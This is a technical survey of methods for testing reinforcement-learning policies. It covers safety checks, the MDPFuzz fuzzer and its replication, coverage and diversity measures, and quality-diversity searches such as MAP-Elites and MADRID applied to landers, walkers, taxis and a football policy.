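The most effective safety check, TarjanSafe, tries the available actions one at a time. An action is acceptable if every state it could lead to is safe, which the algorithm checks in the same way. If no action is acceptable, the state is not safe. The algorithm also recognises loops, because a policy that can circle forever without failing is safe. It stores its results to avoid rechecking earlier states.

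One of their tasks involves a truck that must not drive past the end of a line. Suppose that at each step it changes its speed by one and then moves that many cells, and that the brakes always work. A failing run might look like this:

| Cells left | Speed | Cells needed to stop | Safe? | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | yes | accelerate |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | yes | accelerate |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | no | brake |
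| 0 | 3 | 3 | no | brake, and overshoot |

The policy's fault was to accelerate with seven cells left. Its first acceleration did no harm, and it acted correctly in its last two steps, but by then it was too late.

The procedure found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and in nearly all of those it found exactly one. The team can also limit how many times the alternative policy may depart from the original. If a limit of one departure is enough to avoid the failure, a developer knows that changing a single decision per run would have prevented it, though many avoidable failures needed more changes.

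TarjanSafe judged almost all individual states in a fraction of a second. Checking safety takes less computation than checking cost because the algorithm only has to find one way to stay out of danger, even if it never reaches the goal. For the truck, stopping is enough. A tester checking whether a policy's route has the lowest cost has to rule out every lower-cost route to the goal, which Steinmetz and colleagues found completely infeasible on most of their tasks. The two teams used different tasks and policies, so their results don't show exactly how much time a tester would save.

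Ignoring the goal can also produce odd results. If the only road to a delivery carries a small risk of a crash, taking it counts as a fault, even though the truck cannot do its job otherwise. And if a random event could cause a crash at any moment, no state is safe, so even a very bad policy has no faults under this definition. The definition works best where a policy can guarantee safety.

### Testing along a solved route

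Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, solve the task before they test the policy. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their program tries one action after another until Mario dies, then goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there until it reaches the end of the level. The successful route includes states where the program had to turn back from a fatal branch. They call these boundary states. In each one, one choice leads to certain death and another leads to the goal.

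Each test replays the route up to a boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and then lets the policy play the next 40 steps. The rest of the route shows that success is possible from that point. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10% of the tests at boundary states, while one with a larger set of moves failed in 38%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop.

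The guarantee is weaker in a game with random events, where the same actions may not work twice. The program repeats each action to see its possible outcomes. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, the program needs 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Another test suite tries every short combination of actions just before a boundary state. This can take Mario off the solved route, so some of those tests may be impossible. The method also gives little variety, since all the tests lie on or near one route through the level.

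### Using other policies as referees

Testers can use a second policy to show that a test is passable, without a formal model or a hand-made relaxation. Kang and colleagues count a crash as a fault only if an independently trained policy passes the same test. For this check, they chose the policies with the lowest failure rates they could find.

| Task | Tested policy's failure rate | Referee's failure rate |
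|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.1% | 0% |
| Walking robot | 1.6% | 0% |
| Simulated self-driving car | 7.2% | 2.5% |

The check takes only one extra episode per failure. If the referee passes under the same random events, the test was possible, but if it fails, the test may be impossible or the two policies may share a fault. In the driving task, if the tested policy fails every test the referee fails, the check discards about a third of the tested policy's failures in random testing (2.5 out of 7.2). The failure rates do not show how many of the discarded failures were avoidable.

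Shared faults are a serious possibility, because Lin and colleagues found that policies trained by different algorithms fail in similar regions of the same task. The check could therefore remove an entire kind of failure from the diversity count, and it would penalise a search that is good at finding faults common to many policies. The referees' low failure rates are only slightly reassuring, because they come from random tests, while a fuzzer looks for unusual ones. A tester could count the kinds of failure twice, once with only the confirmed failures and once with the unconfirmed ones included. For a measure such as filled cells, the true number of avoidable kinds lies between the two counts.

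Adding more referees makes it less likely that all of them fail a possible test. Betten and colleagues use a set of m policies to select tests from a pool that any search method can supply. A test x gets the score

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m

if at least one policy passes, and 0 if none does. With five policies, a test that four of them fail scores 0.8, while one that all five fail scores 0. To keep the tests varied, the method calculates two numbers from the policies' trajectories, uses them to place each test in a grid, and keeps only the hardest test in each cell.

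The extra referees help more when they differ from one another. If each of five referees failed a possible test 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five would fail it only 0.03% of the time. If they all had the same weakness, all five would fail it 20% of the time.

Betten and colleagues want a set of tests that developers can reuse for new policies, and in four tasks their selection method exposed more weaknesses across policies than selection with a single policy. The method is less suitable for investigating a particular policy. With a set of five policies, a test that only that policy fails scores 0.2, the lowest score above zero, so any test in the same cell that two or more policies fail will replace it.

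## MDPFuzz: a coverage-guided tester and its replication

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced a fuzzer that several later methods build on. The fuzzer runs the policy from randomly altered starting states and keeps those that bring the policy closer to failure or lead it through unfamiliar sequences of states. A replication later found that the fuzzer usually did at least as well when it ignored whether sequences were unfamiliar.

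### Coverage guidance

The preference for unfamiliar behaviour comes from ordinary software testing. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of a program each input runs, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts so that it can alter them further. It looks for new parts because a test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) studied 19 fuzzers for JavaScript engines (the software that runs code in web browsers), 15 of which use coverage guidance. But the paper calls coverage inefficient on its own, and many of the 15 combine it with something else. Running a line is often not enough to expose a bug in it. For example, a line that divides two numbers may fail only when the divisor is zero.

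A neural network has no comparable list of lines, because every input passes through the same layers. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes dozens of substitutes, most of which count active neurons or patterns of activity. The assumption is that tests that exercise more of a model's internals are more likely to expose errors.

Pang and colleagues treat the policy as a black box and measure coverage by comparing the sequence of states in each episode with the sequences from earlier episodes. They avoid neuron-based criteria partly because those apply to each input separately, whereas a policy responds to hundreds of connected inputs in an episode.

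### The search loop

MDPFuzz first fills a pool with randomly drawn test cases. It runs the policy from each one and records the total reward, r. It then shifts the start by a small random amount Δs, runs the policy again and records the new reward, r′. The sensitivity of the test case is

E = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖

where ‖Δs‖ is the size of the shift. If a lander earns 220 points from one start and 180 from another 5 units away, the sensitivity is 40/5 = 8. If a shift of the same size lowers the reward of another test case from 220 to 210, its sensitivity is 2. High sensitivity means that the policy's results change sharply near that start, so a small mutation has a better chance of producing a failure.

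The main loop then runs until the time is up. MDPFuzz picks a test case from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity, so if the pool held only these two cases, it would pick the more sensitive one 80% of the time. It makes a small random change to the case and runs the policy. If the policy fails, MDPFuzz records the failure and does not return the case to the pool. If the policy passes, MDPFuzz adds the mutated case to the pool on either of two conditions:

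- the reward is lower than the reward of the case it came from, or
- the trajectory has low coverage, meaning that it is unlike the trajectories seen so far.

It discards all other cases. The reward condition moves the search towards failure step by step. For example, a starting state that earns 220 points may be mutated into one that earns 180, then one that earns 90, and then one that leads to a crash. The coverage condition is meant to keep the search from getting stuck in one area.

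Leaving failures out of the pool prevents copies of impossible test cases from taking it over, the problem described earlier. Near-duplicate failures can still occur, because a passing case on the edge of a block of failures can stay in the pool and produce one failure after another.

Pang and colleagues mutate only the start of an episode because changing the world halfway through could create an unrealistic sequence. They also found that a policy can usually recover from a single bad decision. In 1,000 runs of a simulated car, they forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Doing this in 1% of frames caused no collisions, and doing it in half the frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs.

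The test design is meant to exclude impossible tests. The walking robot always gets a flat stretch between two hurdles, and the car starts at rest among vehicles that will not hit it, so it can avoid a crash by staying put. This shows that the car can survive every driving test, but not that it can reach its destination without crashing.

### Coverage as a probability density

To measure how familiar a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_M is, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density from the trajectories it has already seen. Because the next state in a Markov decision process depends only on the present state and action, the density of the whole sequence breaks into one factor for the start and one for each transition:

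p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁)] × … × [p(s_{M−1}, s_M)/p(s_{M−1})]

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the present one. A low product means that the trajectory is unfamiliar.

Two Gaussian mixture models supply the densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of K bell curves,

p(x) = φ₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

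where φ is the weight of a curve, μ its centre and Σ its spread. With enough curves, such a sum can approximate any smooth distribution. Pang and colleagues used ten.

Suppose that a lander's state is just its horizontal distance from the pad's centre in metres, and that the two models give these densities:

| State or pair of states | Density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 |
| 1.2 | 0.194 |
| 0, then 0 | 0.265 |
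| 0, then 1.2 | 0.036 |
| 1.2, then 0 | 0.036 |

A lander that stays over the centre for three steps has a density of

0.399 × (0.265/0.399) × (0.265/0.399) = 0.176

while one that swerves out and back has a density of

0.399 × (0.036/0.399) × (0.036/0.194) = 0.0067

Pang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01, at which only the swerve counts as new. Moving to 1.2 metres and back so quickly is rare, even though a position of 1.2 metres is not.

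After finding a new trajectory, MDPFuzz adjusts both mixtures to include it. In an example from the original paper, this raises one trajectory's density from 0.008 to 0.048, so the search will not keep similar ones unless they lower the reward. The adjustment does not refit the models to all past data, and checking a new trajectory takes as long after 3,000 trajectories as after 100. On one driving task the check took 0.25 seconds, whereas comparing a new trajectory with each of 3,000 old ones took 157 seconds.

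The formula's density depends on the episode's length and the units of measurement, so a threshold of 0.01 has no fixed meaning across tasks. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1, so the product can shrink or grow without limit as an episode gets longer. A 300-step episode has a density of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ if each step contributes a factor of 0.9, and over 2 × 10¹² if each contributes 1.1. Switching the three-step example to centimetres makes each factor 100 times smaller, so the steady lander's density falls from 0.176 to 0.000000176 and its trajectory also counts as new.

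### The original result

Pang and colleagues tested five models for 12 hours each, with three runs per model. MDPFuzz found an average of 162 failures in a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA, a driving simulator, and 88 in a driving policy trained to imitate an expert. It found 124 on the walking robot and 81 in Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. It found 136 in ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. The version they tested consists of 45 neural networks trained on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

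They then removed the coverage condition, so a mutated case entered the pool only if it lowered the reward. This version found fewer failures on every model. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of failures for four hours, after which the coverage-free one found almost nothing and soon stopped because it had run out of test cases. The full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours. It is unclear how the pool could have run out, since the published algorithm never removes a test case from it.

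The paper also reports that coverage guidance led the policy through a wider range of states. However, it measured that range with the same mixture models that guided the search. A search that keeps cases with low density under those models will naturally widen the range they measure, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The experiments also did not compare MDPFuzz with random testing, so they could not show whether it was worth using, with or without coverage guidance.

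### Rerunning the original program

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first tried to reproduce these results with the original program and found several errors. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The stored state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. The program also calculated a shifted starting state for measuring sensitivity but never used it. On the walking robot, a disabled check meant that about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

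The program also differed from the published method. It capped every transition factor at 1, which stops the product from growing with episode length. It updated the single-state mixture with only the first state of each trajectory, and the pair mixture with only 10% of the states. The original authors told Mazouni and Gotlieb that the reduced updates were a compromise between speed and accuracy.

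The coverage-free version existed only for the walking robot, and it still calculated coverage without using it. Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote the missing versions, corrected the errors and ran everything again, three times per task. Given equal time, the coverage-free version found more failures on three of the four corrected tasks: ACAS Xu, the walking robot and Coop Navi. MDPFuzz found more only on CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi errors in place, MDPFuzz found more failures there too, as in the original paper, which suggests that the errors were already present during the original experiments. Correcting the walking robot's empty mutations did not change the result for that task.

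Speed could explain much of this. On the three tasks where it outperformed MDPFuzz, the coverage-free version ran as many tests in less than half the time. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the coverage-free version in the original paper still calculated coverage, which would have removed this advantage. But that alone would not explain why the guided version did better in that paper. Both versions have to run the same number of tests to show whether coverage guidance leads to better test cases.

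### Seven tasks with equal numbers of tests

Mazouni and Gotlieb did this with a new program, written from the published algorithm without the cap or the reduced updates. They added the CartPole, lunar lander and taxi tasks. Each method had 5,000 tests per run, and the fuzzers used 1,000 of these to fill the pool. Each task had five runs, except CARLA, which had three.

| Task | Original program, corrected, equal time | New program, equal tests | Fuzzers against random testing |
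|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Coverage-free ahead | Coverage-free ahead by 175% | Fuzzers ahead |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz ahead | Coverage-free ahead by 33% | Fuzzers ahead |
| Walking robot | Coverage-free ahead | Similar | Fuzzers ahead |
| Coop Navi | Coverage-free ahead | Similar | Fuzzers ahead |
| CartPole | – | Similar | Fuzzers ahead |
| Taxi | – | Similar | Fuzzers ahead |
| Lunar lander | – | Similar | Tied |

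The coverage-free version never found fewer failures than MDPFuzz. On ACAS Xu it found 2.75 times as many (a 175% lead), though its results varied so much between runs that the exact ratio is not reliable. On five tasks, coverage guidance made little difference to the number of failures found. The results are strong evidence that this particular coverage model does not help find more failures.

The results on CARLA are less clear. MDPFuzz won with the original program and lost with the new one, but the two programs calculated coverage differently, so the capped formula may have worked better there. The simulator also has randomness that a tester cannot fully control, and each comparison had only three runs. The experiments do not show which of these factors explains the different results.

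One plausible reason for the poor results is that unfamiliar but safe test cases take mutations away from risky ones. Suppose the pool contains 20 risky cases with a sensitivity of 10, and coverage guidance adds 180 safe ones with a sensitivity of 2. The risky cases' share of the mutations falls from 100% to 200/560, or 36%. If mutating a risky case causes a failure 10% of the time and mutating a safe one 0.5% of the time, the search's success rate drops from 10% to 3.9%. Adding the safe cases is worthwhile only if some of them lead to failures that the search would otherwise have missed. The replication did not measure how the pool changed, so this explanation is untested.

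Calculating coverage also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. In the original CARLA experiments, about 3,500 tests took 12 hours, or 12 seconds each, and a 0.25-second coverage check adds only 2% to that. How much coverage guidance slows testing, relative to the total running time, therefore depends largely on how slow the simulator is.

Poorly chosen settings probably do not explain the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, as well as 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and the weight given to new trajectories. No combination was best across the tasks, and most differences were small. The threshold hardly mattered because most densities were either close to zero or enormous, as expected from a long product. Averaging the log density over the steps would avoid this, but it would be a different coverage measure from the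 one they tested.

The tie on the lunar lander is puzzling. When Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced opening pushes, about 0.5% failed, and the failures were denser in some areas, including one corner of the range. A search that mutates promising cases should benefit from this clustering. But at that rate, 5,000 random tests produce only about 25 failures, and the number typically varies by about five from run to run. A 20% improvement would be no larger than this variation, so a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected in five runs.

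### Did the fuzzers find varied failures?

These comparisons measure the number of failures but not their variety. Coverage guidance could still be worthwhile if it found fewer but more varied failures, as might be expected of a search for unfamiliar behaviour.

The replication's only evidence on this comes from maps of the failing test cases. Mazouni and Gotlieb drew them with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. On the walker, cart, lander and taxi, the failures from all three methods were spread over the same areas. On ACAS Xu, each method found some clusters of its own and shared others.

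On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found failures across a wide area, while both fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters that random testing covered less. The fuzzers found more failures on these tasks, so a smaller sample cannot explain their narrower spread. The narrower spread fits a loop that keeps returning to starts where the reward has already fallen. In CARLA, however, t-SNE reduces 406 dimensions to two, which can make the size of a cluster on the map misleading. The maps also show only input diversity. A stronger comparison would measure output diversity on equal numbers of failures from each method.

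Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast with an updated version of MDPFuzz, which they adopted because of the replication. This version found the most unique crashes on all three of their tasks but had the lowest output diversity on CARLA.

### Other measures of novelty

Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against MDPFuzz's coverage model, but say that more research is needed before extending this conclusion to coverage guidance in general. Other coverage models could behave quite differently. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes criteria that divide the ranges of states and actions seen in training into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. One of these criteria counts combinations of states and actions, so it can detect a new action in a familiar state, whereas MDPFuzz's density model uses only states.

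*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents another alternative, CureFuzz. It uses two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each state the policy visits. Its predictions improve for familiar kinds of state, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one. A trajectory's novelty is the average squared error over its states. Averaging avoids the problem of the long product because a longer episode does not automatically get an extreme score.

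He and colleagues report that CureFuzz finds more failures, and more distinct types of failure, than the earlier state of the art. But CureFuzz also changes how the search selects test cases, by combining each case's novelty with its estimated chance of causing a crash, so the improvement may come as much from the selection rule as from the novelty score. To isolate the score's effect, a researcher would need to compare CureFuzz with a copy that ignores novelty, as Mazouni and Gotlieb compared MDPFuzz with its coverage-free version.

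### Neuron coverage and earlier evidence

Work on neuron coverage, which counts active neurons, had raised doubts about coverage before the replication. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes an early study by Trujillo and colleagues of two networks trained on the hill-climbing car task. Higher neuron coverage went with lower reward, apparently because extensive exploration activated more neurons without increasing the reward. This suggests that neuron coverage is a poor measure of policy quality, but it does not show whether test cases with higher coverage expose more faults.

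*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* investigated that question for image classifiers. These differ from reinforcement-learning policies because each test is one image with one correct label, and no decision affects the next input. The study used small networks that recognise digits, clothes, everyday objects and house numbers. It compared seven coverage criteria, including neuron coverage, with geometric diversity, a measure of how varied a set of images is.

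Geometric diversity starts by running each image through a separate, pretrained network that converts it into a list of features. If the rows of a matrix V are these lists, the diversity of the set is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Take two images with two features each. If their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they have nothing in common and G = 1. If the second image's features are (0.9, 0.44) instead, it closely resembles the first and G is only about 0.19. The calculation never runs the classifier under test.

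The researchers drew 60 random sets of images for each of 30 combinations of classifier, dataset and set size. They counted faults as clusters of similar misclassified images, then measured how the number of faults in a set correlated with its diversity or coverage. The correlation with geometric diversity was positive and statistically significant in all 30 combinations. The correlation with coverage was significant in 0 to 5 combinations, depending on the criterion, and in 2 for neuron coverage.

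These counts exaggerate the contrast. With 60 sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and most of the correlations for geometric diversity were between 0.25 and 0.39. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking. Some coverage criteria fell just short of the cut-off and counted as failures. Of the 210 coverage correlations, 18 were positive and significant, while chance alone would produce about five. Diversity therefore predicted the number of faults more consistently than coverage did, but neither predicted it well.

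There is also some evidence for using clusters to count faults. The researchers retrained two of the classifiers on most of the images in one cluster at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the images held back from the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The images in a cluster therefore seem to share a weakness, though not one completely separate from the weaknesses in other clusters.

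The same pretrained network supplied the features for both the clusters and the diversity score, so a set that is spread out by one measure might automatically score well on the other. To check for this, the researchers grouped all the test images, including those the classifiers had labelled correctly, and counted how many groups each set covered. Sets that covered more groups did not contain significantly more faults. This makes an automatic link less likely, but the researchers ran the check on only two of the six classifier-dataset pairs.

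The result may not carry over to policies. The nearest equivalent of a varied set of images is a varied set of starting configurations, and different configurations can lead to the same trajectory, as those of failures 1 and 7 did in the invented lander example.

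## Quality-diversity search on a lander, a walker, a taxi and a football team

MDPFuzz prioritizes unfamiliar trajectories but, unlike quality-diversity search, does not sort them into kinds. Quality-diversity algorithms are evolutionary algorithms, which improve a collection of candidates by repeatedly altering some of them and keeping the better results. They look for the best candidate of each kind rather than only the single best one, which is the goal of an ordinary evolutionary search.

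Roboticists typically use quality-diversity search to find policies. For a robot in a maze, it might find several different routes out, each as fast as possible. Mazouni and colleagues adapted it to testing by keeping the policy fixed and evolving the test cases. Their search looks for starting configurations from which the policy does badly, and groups them by how the policy behaves in the episode.

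### How the two searches work

Let f(x) be the total reward that the policy earns from test case x, and b(x) the behaviour descriptor of the resulting episode. For every possible behaviour b, the search looks for

x*(b) = the test case with the lowest f(x) among all x with b(x) = b

Mazouni and colleagues minimise reward because a pass-or-fail verdict gives the search too little guidance. Two safe landings both pass, but one that scores 120 points is probably closer to a crash than one that scores 250.

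They tried two algorithms. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, divides the possible behaviours into a grid, here 50 by 50, and stores one test case per cell:

1. Draw 1,000 random test cases, run the policy from each and put each one in the cell that matches its behaviour. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lowest reward.
2. Pick a stored test case and make a slightly altered copy.
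3. Run the policy from the copy, and work out its reward and its cell.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or holds a test case with a higher reward. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then list the stored test cases that failed.

On the lander, the grid covers position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground. With the ranges from the earlier invented example, each cell is 0.4 metres wide and 0.2 metres per second high. One stored test case makes the craft touch down at 1.3 metres and 2.1 metres per second, for a reward of 140. Three altered copies of it could fare as follows:

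| Copy | First contact (m) | Speed (m/s) | Reward | Reward already in its cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 90 | 140 (the parent) | replaces the parent |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 150 | empty | stored |
| 3 | −3.1 | 4.5 | −60 | −120 | discarded |

The search keeps copy 2, even though it led to a better landing than its parent, because no earlier test case had produced that behaviour. Further mutations of it may reach other empty cells. Copy 3 causes a crash, but the search discards it because its cell already holds a test case with a worse one.

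Unlike MDPFuzz, which never mutates a failing test case again, MAP-Elites can keep mutating one as long as it stays in the grid, so it can explore a region of failures. Near-copies cannot fill the collection because they compete for the same few cells. Test cases that no policy could pass are still a problem because they tend to earn very low rewards. One of them can hold its cell for the rest of the search and keep out an avoidable failure that belongs in the same cell. The walker's courses are designed to exclude such cases, but Mazouni and colleagues do not say the same of the lander's opening pushes.

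Mazouni and colleagues included a second algorithm, Novelty Search, to see whether a search needs the reward. Novelty Search ignores the reward and scores each test case by the average distance from its descriptor to the three nearest descriptors found so far. It favours high scorers as parents of the next generation, and keeps an archive of novel behaviours to compare later ones with. On the lander and walker, a behaviour enters the archive if its score is above 0.005. For example, a behaviour whose three nearest neighbours are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.012 away scores 0.007 and is added.

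The walker's descriptor is the robot's average position relative to the goal and the average angle of its body over the episode. The taxi's descriptor is the number of actions the policy takes to pick up the passenger and the number it then takes to drop the passenger off. A taxi test fails if the policy drives into a wall or attempts an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger who is not on board.

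### Results against random testing

Each method had 5,000 tests per run. Mazouni and colleagues repeated every run with 10 random seeds and reported the medians. They also made the simulators deterministic, so each test case always led to the same trajectory. The table shows the change relative to random testing.

| Measure | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
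| Failures, lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | no gain |
| Failures, taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |
| Grid cells with a failure, lander | +189% | +138% | no clear change |
| Grid cells with a failure, walker and taxi | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Only MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search did best on the walker, but its results on the lander varied widely between seeds. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this variation to the method's dependence on the first generation, which is random.

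Novelty Search does not use the reward, yet on the lander it found about two and a half times as many failures as random testing. The likely reason is that its descriptor covers the craft's speed and position when it first touches the ground. Unusual values often mean a crash, because the craft has come down very fast or far from the pad. The walker's average position is similarly linked to failure, because a robot that falls early doesn't get far. The taxi's action counts are probably less closely linked to whether it hits a wall, and Novelty Search did worse than random testing there. Mazouni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

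All these figures compare methods given the same number of tests. When Kang and colleagues later gave each method the same amount of time, a quality-diversity fuzzer found about 9% fewer crashes on the walker than random testing did.

### How much of the variety comes from finding more failures

Mazouni and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults, but on the lander, the only one of the three tasks where the failures filled clearly more cells, the number of failures rose just as much. MAP-Elites found up to 3.1 times as many failures there as random testing and filled 2.9 times as many failing cells. For Novelty Search the ratios were 2.5 and 2.4, so neither search filled more failing cells per failure than random testing.

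A search with no preference for variety could have produced the same rise. At the lander failure rate from the MDPFuzz replication, random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests and MAP-Elites about 77. If failures fell at random into 500 equally likely cells, 25 of them would fill about 24 cells and 77 would fill about 71, or 2.9 times as many. If only 100 cells could hold failures, the ratio would be 2.4, so a measured ratio of 2.9 would suggest extra variety. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method would show whether those from MAP-Elites are more varied.

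The result still has practical value because MAP-Elites tripled the number of failures without just collecting near-copies of a few crashes. In 5,000 landings, it finds about as many failing cells as random testing might find in 15,000. But the benefit comes from finding failures faster, and the experiment does not show that the grid was responsible. The experiment lacks a comparison with a version of MAP-Elites that minimises reward and keeps failing parents but has no grid. MDPFuzz is a poor substitute because it differs in several other ways.

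On the walker, Novelty Search found 56% more failures than random testing, but they were not clearly more varied, since they filled about the same number of cells.

The finding that failures from these searches ended up to 30% closer together on the lander needs similar care, because extra failures alone reduce the distances between neighbours. If n failures spread evenly through a region with d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to

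n^(−1/d)

For 3.1 times as many failures, that means a drop of 43% in two dimensions, 31% in three and 13% in eight. The lander's state has eight dimensions, but landers that have crashed on the ground vary in fewer of them. The extra failures alone could therefore account for the whole 30%.

On the taxi task, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but its episodes unexpectedly ended in states about 40% further apart than those from random testing. For failing episodes alone, the final states were up to 50% further apart. Every method ran 5,000 tests, so the number of tests cannot explain the 40% difference. MDPFuzz's preference for unfamiliar trajectories may have produced more varied final states in this task, even though it did not help find failures.

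### Changing the description of behaviour

A tester has to choose the descriptor before the search begins, usually without knowing which will work. Mazouni and colleagues repeated the walker experiment with three other pairs of descriptors, drawn from a list that also included the force at the joints, how often both feet left the ground, and the angle and speed of the hips.

MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing across the four pairs, while Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer to 90% more. MAP-Elites uses the reward as well as the descriptor to guide its search, so an unhelpful descriptor harms it less than it harms Novelty Search, which uses only the descriptor. The 90% increase was the best result any method achieved on the walker, but a tester could hardly have picked the descriptor that produced it in advance.

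None of the four pairs made the failures clearly more varied. The number of failing cells stayed close to that of random testing each time, and the distances between failing end states changed by less than 11%, in no consistent direction. The descriptors were all averages over an episode, which may hide what happens at the moment of failure. A robot that walks well for 300 steps and then trips has nearly the same average body angle whether it falls forwards or backwards. A descriptor of the last second before the fall might separate the two, but the study did not include one.

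### Policies in a world with random events

Fixing the random events makes the grid easy to update, but the search then misses failures that occur only under other random events. If the random events vary, the same opening push might lead to a safe landing in nine runs and a crash in the tenth, in different places each time, so the test case no longer has a single reward or a single cell. If the search runs it only once and that run crashes, it will store a mostly harmless test case as the worst in its cell, and one that fails half the time may then not replace it. Running each test case 10 times makes such mistakes less likely, but a budget of 5,000 episodes then covers only 500 test cases.

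In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a 2026 journal article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to random executions. They run each test case several times and use the runs to define a descriptor that works for any task, so the tester no longer has to know that contact speed matters for a lander. They again try two quality-diversity algorithms on three tasks, and examine how the number of runs per test case affects the results.

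According to the abstract, the method improves fault diversity "without significantly reducing fault discovery" and does not necessarily need knowledge of the task. This is a weaker claim about the number of faults than the team made in 2024, when it reported that the method improved both number and diversity. The claim about diversity could be more interesting, though, because if the failures were more varied without being more numerous, the added variety could not be a by-product of finding more of them, as it could be on the lander.

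### Searching for a football team's mistakes

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied MAP-Elites to a much harder task, Google Research Football, a simulated game with eleven players on each side. They tested TiZero, a policy that controls every player on a team except the goalkeeper. TiZero took 45 days to train on a large computer cluster and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. Their search, MADRID, looks for positions on the pitch from which TiZero plays worse than it could.

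Each test case gives the coordinates of 20 players and the ball, a total of 42 numbers. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match. When team A plays team B from position θ, the result V(A, B) is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does.

Because no team could score from some positions, Samvelyan and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best possible policy and the one under test. They put a reference policy R in place of the unknown best one:

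regret = V(R, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

TiZero is the opponent in both terms of the regret, so the difference between them comes from replacing TiZero with R on the other team. Suppose R scores in three of four matches and the fourth has no goal, for an average of 0.75. From the same position, TiZero scores once against itself, concedes once and draws twice, for an average of 0. The regret is then 0.75, which points to a likely weakness in how TiZero plays from that position.

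The 51 reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple scripted bots. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps a separate grid for each reference policy, making 8,160 cells in total. It mutates a stored position by slightly moving the players and the ball, and keeps the result if it has higher regret than the position already in the cell. Unlike the lander's descriptor, the position of the ball is part of the starting configuration, so the grid produces variety in the inputs, though not necessarily in the ways TiZero goes wrong.

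The reference policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the positions MADRID stored, and scored in about 70%. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with a version that kept the same grid but drew every new position at random. The two did about equally well early on, but MADRID did better later, which suggests that mutating stored positions helps. The researchers did not compare MADRID with a search for high regret that had no grid, so they did not measure the benefit of seeking variety.

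Chance may also inflate the regret scores, because each one rests on only four matches per pairing and the search keeps the highest score it finds. Suppose R and TiZero are equally good everywhere, and each match has a 30% chance of a goal for either side. The estimated regret would still reach 1 or more about 5% of the time. With 5,000 rounds of search spread over 160 cells, each cell gets about 31 attempts, so about four in five cells would end up with a regret of at least 1 by luck alone. Goals may be rarer than that, which would make the effect smaller. Replaying the stored positions with fresh random events would show how much of the regret was real.

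The recorded matches are more convincing evidence. Samvelyan and colleagues looked through the positions with the highest regret and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passes to teammates who are clearly offside, shoots into its own goal, tries to score from narrow angles when it could move to a better position, and ignores unmarked teammates. In some positions the whole team runs the wrong way, and in others the player with the ball runs back and forth aimlessly.

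The list also shows that filled cells can far outnumber faults, since 8,160 cells led to only 11 weaknesses that people could name. Some of those 11 may share a cause. Two of them reflect the TiZero players' habit of always sprinting. The players cannot get the ball from an opponent who dribbles slowly, and they miss easy chances because they shoot while running. Training them to slow down might fix both weaknesses.

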